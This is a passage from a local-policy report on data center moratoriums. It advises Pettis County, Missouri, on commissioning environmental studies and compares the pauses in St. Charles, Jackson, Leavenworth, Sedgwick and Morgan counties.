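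Land and house prices may also move in opposite directions. A farmer with a flat field beside a substation could get a much higher price because another developer might want it, while the owner of a house across the road could lose buyers because of the noise. An average for the whole area might show no change because the gains and losses offset each other. The Pettis study should therefore report homes and farmland separately, and by distance from the data center.

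### What an environmental impact study involves

When no law says what an environmental impact study must include, the contract with the consultant sets the requirements. A useful contract would require the consultant to describe the project, measure present conditions, estimate how the project would change them, and compare ways to reduce the harm. It would also require the consultant to provide the raw measurements so that another expert could check the conclusions. A judge criticized the county's landfill order partly because no consultant had studied the claimed health effects, so the Pettis commissioners have good reason to want evidence that would hold up in court.

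The work could take from weeks to years. A consultant could review maps and existing reports in two or three months. A noise survey takes a week or two of recording, while measuring wells through wet and dry seasons takes about a year. In 2023, Congress generally gave federal agencies two years to finish a full environmental impact statement, and a county study of one 50-megawatt data center should take less time than that.

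The developer usually pays for the studies when it needs the government's approval. To keep the consultant independent, the county can choose the firm and supervise the work itself, using money the developer deposits. The developer should be able to correct factual errors but not edit the conclusions.

Requiring such studies is hard in Miller County, which has no zoning. Newton asked the commissioners whether they would require independent studies of electricity, water and noise, at the developer's expense, before anyone issued permits. They said they would, but they did not know how to do it or who would start the studies. "They don't need commission approval to build here," said Presiding Commissioner Kevin Cardwell. Kratos does not want a tax abatement, so the commissioners cannot offer one in exchange for a study. They had also asked their attorney about a temporary moratorium, and Cardwell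 said the attorney told them "it would be a guaranteed lawsuit."

Unless a developer comes forward, Pettis County will probably have to pay for its own study. The commissioners could keep the cost down by studying local conditions first and leaving the rest until there is a proposal:

| Subject | What Pettis County can study now | What depends on a specific project |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Spare capacity and the rules for large customers | Power demand, connection costs and contract terms |
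| Water | Well levels, streams and spare capacity in public systems | Cooling system, water source and peak demand |
| Noise and exhaust | Existing sound, air quality and the location of homes | Layout, fans, generators and operating hours |
| Jobs | Local skills and commuting patterns | Staffing and use of local contractors |
| Tax revenue | Tax rates in each district | Value of equipment, replacement schedule and any abatement |
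| Property values | Past sales of homes and farmland | Site, screening and distance from neighbors |

The commissioners could also ask the consultant to test a few hypothetical projects, such as a 50-megawatt data center with closed-loop cooling and a 500-megawatt one with its own gas plant. The results could show how large a project would have to be to exceed the capacity of a substation or water system, though they would not predict what a real developer would do. The commissioners could then write limits on noise and water use that apply to any design.

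Even a study of a specific project can go out of date. Beale Infrastructure's data center in De Soto, Kansas, southwest of Kansas City, doubled from its initial designs to four buildings and nearly 2.9 million square feet (Mellott, 2026, *De Soto's data center project doubled in size from initial designs*). One resident called the change "a breach of understanding with this community." A study of the smaller version would have underestimated the construction and probably the power demand. Any approval or agreement that relies on a study should therefore state the largest project the consultant examined and require a new study if the developer wants to exceed it.

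## What became of moratoria elsewhere

Pettis County's moratorium is too recent to judge by its results, but several other local governments started theirs earlier. By early December 2026, St. Charles, Missouri, had turned its pause into a permanent ban on large data centers. Leavenworth County, Kansas, had written rules that do not apply to the project residents were worried about. Sedgwick County, Kansas, and Morgan County, Illinois, had extended their pauses, and Jackson County, Missouri, had two weeks left in its own.

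| | What prompted it | Length | Work during the pause | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Charles | A $1 billion project near the city's wells | One year from 22 August 2025 | Staff drafted a zoning change | Permanent ban on large data centers, 19 May 2026 |
| Jackson County | A data center in Independence | 180 days from 22 June 2026 | Public forum on new rules | Due to end about 19 December |
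| Leavenworth County | A proposed 1,100-acre project | 90 days from May 2026 | Planners drafted rules | Lapsed in August; permanent rules on 2 December |
| Sedgwick County | Land deals by two energy companies | 90 days from 14 January 2026, extended three times | Research, town halls and a survey | Extended on 2 September; new end date unclear |
| Morgan County | Unclear | First period unclear; six more months approved on 26 October 2026 | Meetings and expert advice planned | Extension in force |

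### St. Charles

In the summer of 2025, residents of St. Charles, a city northwest of St. Louis, learned of a proposed data center called Project Cumulus. CRG, a developer tied to the construction company Clayco, wanted to build it near Highway 370 for roughly $1 billion, according to *Missouri Moratoria* (2026), part of a national dataset. Residents objected to the secrecy and feared for their water. Grumke (2025) reported in *Outrage over secretive Missouri data center pushes city to ban new applications* that the developer withdrew its zoning application before the city council could vote, and that on 22 August the council voted unanimously to stop accepting data center applications for a year.

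St. Charles' zoning code treated a data center as a warehouse, according to the city's *Special Session of the City Council* (2025). The council therefore told staff to refuse applications for every permit a builder would need, from grading to occupancy, while they studied the code. Pettis County probably has few such permits to refuse.

St. Charles staff drafted an amendment that took data centers out of the warehouse category and left them off the lists of permitted and conditional uses. The council approved the exclusion 7–1 on 19 May 2026, three months before the moratorium would have ended, according to *Floodplain Win*, a post by GRHA, a conservation group that opposed the project. Audacy's *Measure to permanently ban large data centers in St. Charles approved* reported that small server rooms in hospitals, colleges and offices are exempt.

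### Jackson County

Jackson County contains Independence and much of Kansas City. Nebius, a Dutch technology company, broke ground in May on a data center in Independence, where it plans four buildings on 400 acres. Residents had protested at council meetings and sued to force a citywide vote, but a judge dismissed the suit, KSHB 41 reported.

County legislator Sean Smith introduced a 120-day moratorium on 6 April. According to *Data Overload* (Boone, 2026), an article in a Kansas City business magazine, he argued that the timing was good because no application was pending, so the county could write rules without a particular company in mind. Pettis County may also have no application pending. The legislature in Smith's county took eleven weeks to pass the ordinance, by then 180 days long, and a developer could have applied at any time before it passed.

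The ordinance covers battery storage as well as data centers. It is meant to give the county time to write long-term rules and improve notice to neighbors. It did not stop Nebius, whose site lies inside a city with its own zoning.

Jackson County legislators discussed new rules at a public forum on 1 October, more than halfway through the moratorium (Gamboa, 2026, *Jackson County legislators push to establish new data center guardrails*). It is unclear whether they have since adopted any rules or will extend the moratorium.

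### Leavenworth County

Cloverleaf Infrastructure wants to build Project Bluestem, a data center and power plant, near Tonganoxie, west of Kansas City. The company has said the project could need up to 1.2 gigawatts, 24 times the demand of the project near Eldon. In May 2026 the county commissioners stopped data center development in the unincorporated area for 90 days.

That was not long enough to finish the rules. On 5 August, Commissioner Mike Stieben proposed an extension to 31 January so that three newly elected commissioners could take part in the decision. The proposal failed 3–2, and the moratorium lapsed. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Leavenworth Co. officials reverse course, slow down on data center* (2026) reported that the commissioners voted 4–1 a week later to reconsider.

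On the evening of the second vote, the county's planning commission voted 8–1 to send the draft rules back for more work. Andrew Gribble, who cast the only vote against, pointed out that the county now had neither rules nor a moratorium, so a developer could apply for a special use permit. Nobody had applied yet, according to KCUR's *To stop a massive data center from moving in* (2026).

Steve Skeet, a member of the planning commission, wrote on social media that most or all of the planning commissioners opposed the data center. County Commissioner Vanessa Reid warned that this exposed the county to a lawsuit, since the planning commissioners might soon have to consider an application. Skeet told KCUR that he would listen to everyone. The Pettis commissioners could also be accused of prejudging the issue if they announced a conclusion before their studies were complete.

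More than 1,000 people signed in at a county commission meeting about Bluestem on 16 September, according to *1,100 turn out at meeting Wednesday against Project Bluestem data center proposal* (Gamboa, 2026). On 2 December the commissioners approved a new zoning district, limits on sound and extra requirements for power plants. When a data center closes, its owner must also remove the equipment above ground and restore the site.

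But the rules are not retroactive, and the planning commission was due to hold a zoning hearing on the Bluestem land the following week. Cloverleaf can choose whether to comply (Kaminski, 2026, *Kansas livestock producers, Leavenworth County join movement to restrict data center development*). It is unclear whether the commissioners renewed the moratorium. If they had kept it in force until the rules were ready, Cloverleaf would probably have had to comply with them.

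### Sedgwick County

Kansas began offering large data centers a 20-year exemption from state and local taxes in July 2025. Sedgwick County residents northwest of Wichita then noticed a surge in land deals. Monarch Energy and NextEra Energy agreed to buy or take options on more than 1,000 acres. On 14 January 2026 the county commissioners told planners to stop accepting data center applications for 90 days.

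Commissioners in Sedgwick County, Kansas, extended their pause to June, then to 11 September, and a third time at their 2 September meeting, according to TSnews' *Sedgwick County extends data center moratorium again*. The second extension was needed partly because Kansas requires 20 days' public notice before planners consider new zoning rules, and staff could not fit that in before the June deadline. Commissioner Jim Howell also said he had "a ton of questions" that nobody had answered, HPPR's *Sedgwick County's data center ban continues as commissioners approve second extension* (2026) reported.

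Sedgwick County used the time to commission research on data centers' design, energy needs, economic impact and regulation, and to survey residents. The commissioners held a town hall and a roundtable in March, and staff presented their work at another public meeting that month (Sedgwick County, 2026). The county was trying to fill a gap in its rules. Planners could have applied the rules for offices, utilities or outdoor storage to a data center, but none of those covers everything in one.

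Sedgwick County's *A Resolution Extending an Interim Development Control* (2026) set the second extension to end on 11 September or when new zoning rules took effect, whichever came first. The Pettis commissioners could adapt that wording so that their moratorium ends on a fixed date, or earlier if new rules take effect.

### Morgan County

Morgan County, in west central Illinois, resembles Pettis County most closely in size and government. It had 32,915 people at the 2020 census, a little over half of them in Jacksonville, the county seat, and three commissioners run it. It is the best match of the five if it also lacks zoning and a formal proposal, but neither point is clear. It is also unclear when its first moratorium began or what prompted it.

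On 26 October, eleven days after Pettis County acted, the Morgan County commissioners unanimously extended their moratorium by six months. Commissioner Michael Woods said they needed the time to hold public meetings and bring in experts to help them set rules, according to WLDS's *Six Month Moratorium Extension for Data Centers* (2026). Those tasks belong at the start of a moratorium, which suggests that the commissioners had not accomplished much during the original period.

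Chairman Mike Wankel also wanted to see what Illinois lawmakers did in their November session. Bottar reported in *Data Centers on the fast track have officials racing to catch up* that Governor JB Pritzker praised tax incentives for data centers in 2019 but paused new ones for two years from July 2026. The Pettis commissioners might likewise be tempted to wait for Missouri's legislature.

### How many moratoriums there are, and how they end

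There is no reliable national total for data center moratoriums. The 348 texts in *Moratorium Nation* include pauses on energy projects, so that figure is too broad. The *Missouri Moratoria* page, which draws on council records and staff reports, listed only three in the state as of April 2026, including one in Jackson County that was still a proposal.

That count was soon out of date. Maryville, St. Joseph and the counties of Jackson, Webster, Nodaway and Pettis all passed moratoriums between May and October. Urbano (2026) reported in the weekly trade newsletter *Data Centers* that eight jurisdictions nationwide approved new ones in the week of 14–18 September. That pace would mean more than 400 a year, but one week may not be typical, and Urbano may have missed some.

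None of these counts gives the share of moratoriums that end in new rules, a ban or nothing. Extensions are easy to find:

- **Spokane County, Washington,** moved its deadline from 15 December 2026 to 1 June 2027, according to KXLY's *Spokane County extends data center construction pause until June 2027* (2026).
- **Lexington, Kentucky,** passed a moratorium in June 2026 and extended it four months later to 31 October 2027, according to City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026).
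- **McPherson County, Kansas,** paused data centers in August 2025 and later moved the end date from March to December 2026, according to *Kansas Moratoria*, from the same dataset as the Missouri page.

Bans also attract attention. Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium and later banned data centers larger than 12,500 square feet. A moratorium that expires is less likely to make the news. The city of Peculiar, south of Kansas City, paused data centers for 100 days in August 2024, and the dataset's compilers could not confirm what happened afterward. Failed proposals, such as the one in Hood County, Texas, do not appear in a count of adopted moratoriums.

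### Elections and party lines

Officials have a political reason to pause. In April 2026, Festus voters removed half of the city council, which had approved a $6 billion data center deal. Two council members in Independence who had supported incentives for Nebius lost their seats the same month. Rick Belleville, one of the new Festus members, told Bottar that a town that is offered millions of dollars needs to "slow down" and understand how a data center would affect it.

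Opposition to data centers crosses party lines in both Missouri and Kansas, as Edgell found. Cindy Holscher, a Democrat, voted for the Kansas tax exemption as a state senator, then changed her mind. She was elected governor in November and has proposed a temporary statewide moratorium. Chase Blasi, the Republican majority leader of the Kansas Senate, had already tried to pass a three-year ban for counties with a recent drought. In November, voters in four Kansas cities approved some form of temporary ban.

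Farmers are divided too. The Kansas Livestock Association, which has about 5,600 members, adopted a policy that protects neighboring landowners and requires companies to restore the land, but it did not endorse a pause. Its legislative director, Aaron Popelka, told Kaminski that some members saw data centers as a chance to sell land and make money.

### Whether a pause leads to better rules

Moratoriums have so far had a mixed record of producing the better rules that supporters usually promise. St. Charles ended with a ban, which needed much less technical work than limits on noise or water. Councilman Brian Gould credited the residents who had come to the meeting. Sedgwick County did extensive research but had not finished its rules when it extended the pause in September.

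Leavenworth County produced detailed rules nearly four months after its moratorium lapsed. It evidently did not need a moratorium to write them, but it did need one to make sure they applied to Bluestem.

St. Louis city departments spent months on research and published a report and proposed framework in February 2026 (City of St. Louis, 2026). In April, weeks after the mayor had asked for a delay, the city gave final approval to a data center project near the Armory (KBIA, *Data center project near Armory gets final approval from city*, 2026). In September the aldermen unanimously approved limits on where data centers can go and requirements on energy and water (St. Louis American, *St. Louis tightens data center rules*, 2026).

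There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a pause can keep a project from getting approval while officials are still writing the rules. It is harder to tell whether a pause leads to better rules. That would require comparing places that paused with places that did not, to see whether their rules survived lawsuits and kept the noise down, and most of the rules are too new for that.

### Whether projects move to the next county

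Business groups often warn that a moratorium only moves projects to neighboring areas. Boone made this argument about Jackson County, which is part of a 16-county metropolitan area in two states. Developers compare sites across the whole area, and several neighboring counties were still open to them. The argument is plausible, but Boone named no project that had moved because of a moratorium, and Jackson County had not yet passed one.

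None of the five cases clearly shows a project moving elsewhere. The best candidate is St. Charles, since data center construction continues elsewhere around St. Louis. In September the Ferguson council voted 4–3 for a $1.8 billion data center on a former Emerson campus, with up to $1.5 billion in tax incentives (Brown, 2026, *Ferguson approves $1.8 billion data center project*). But a different developer withdrew from St. Charles, and the Ferguson proposal had stalled in May before the council revived it.

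Cloverleaf stayed in Leavenworth County during the moratorium. KCUR reported that the company had given up on a project in Wisconsin for lack of local support, so opposition can drive a developer away. The Kansas project may not have replaced the Wisconsin one, though, because a developer may pursue several sites at once.

Jackson County suggests a different problem, which is that a developer can turn to a city inside the same county instead of moving to another one. Nebius did this, and a developer interested in Pettis County could likewise turn to Sedalia.

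A county's risk of losing a project probably grows with the length of the moratorium. A company that expects to spend a year on permits and power contracts loses little from a 90-day moratorium, but it may not wait three years. A county that lost a project would lose the tax revenue but avoid the noise and the demand on its wells.

### How long a pause should last

People who want longer pauses argue that residents cannot learn about an unfamiliar industry in a few weeks. In *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, recommends at least 180 days, twice as long as the first pauses in Leavenworth and Sedgwick counties. In St. Joseph, north of Kansas City, many residents asked for 18 months and a citizens' advisory committee. The council unanimously chose 12 months, according to KQ2's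 *St. Joseph City Council approves data center pause, delays Benton parking ordinance* (2026).

Harvey and Saline counties in Kansas chose three-year moratoria. Ryan Baty, a Sedgwick County commissioner, called that "a political decision," and his colleague Pete Meitzner thought several counties were considering long pauses to avoid controversy and see what others did. Meitzner also worried that long delays would discourage economic development.

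Some unions oppose even short pauses, because their members build data centers. When Lansing, Michigan, considered a six-month moratorium in July, Jason Brown of UA Local 333, a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, warned that it could hurt the local economy. He said it felt as if the city were "unwilling to hear any new ideas," according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). The council passed the moratorium 7–1. The AI company Deep Green had withdrawn its proposal for downtown Lansing in April, so the union had less at stake by then.

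Boone, who was skeptical of Jackson County's pause, thought developers could accept one with a clear end date and stated goals, but that an open-ended halt was more likely to deter them. That is a fair criticism of the Pettis moratorium, but a moratorium with an end date also makes planning difficult if it is often extended. A developer in Sedgwick County faced end dates in April, June and September, and then another extension. Commissioner Jeff Blubaugh said the county could keep adding 90 days if it still lacked answers.

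The time these governments needed is a better guide to how long a moratorium should last than either side's preferences. St. Charles took nearly nine months to replace its moratorium with a ban, even though a ban is a simple rule. Leavenworth County adopted permanent rules about seven months after its pause began, and Sedgwick County was still working after almost eight. Six months would probably be too short for Pettis County, which has to commission a study first. A one-year moratorium that ends early if the commissioners adopt rules would be more realistic, and it would not pass the one-year mark after which the Supreme Court suggested courts should be especially skeptical.
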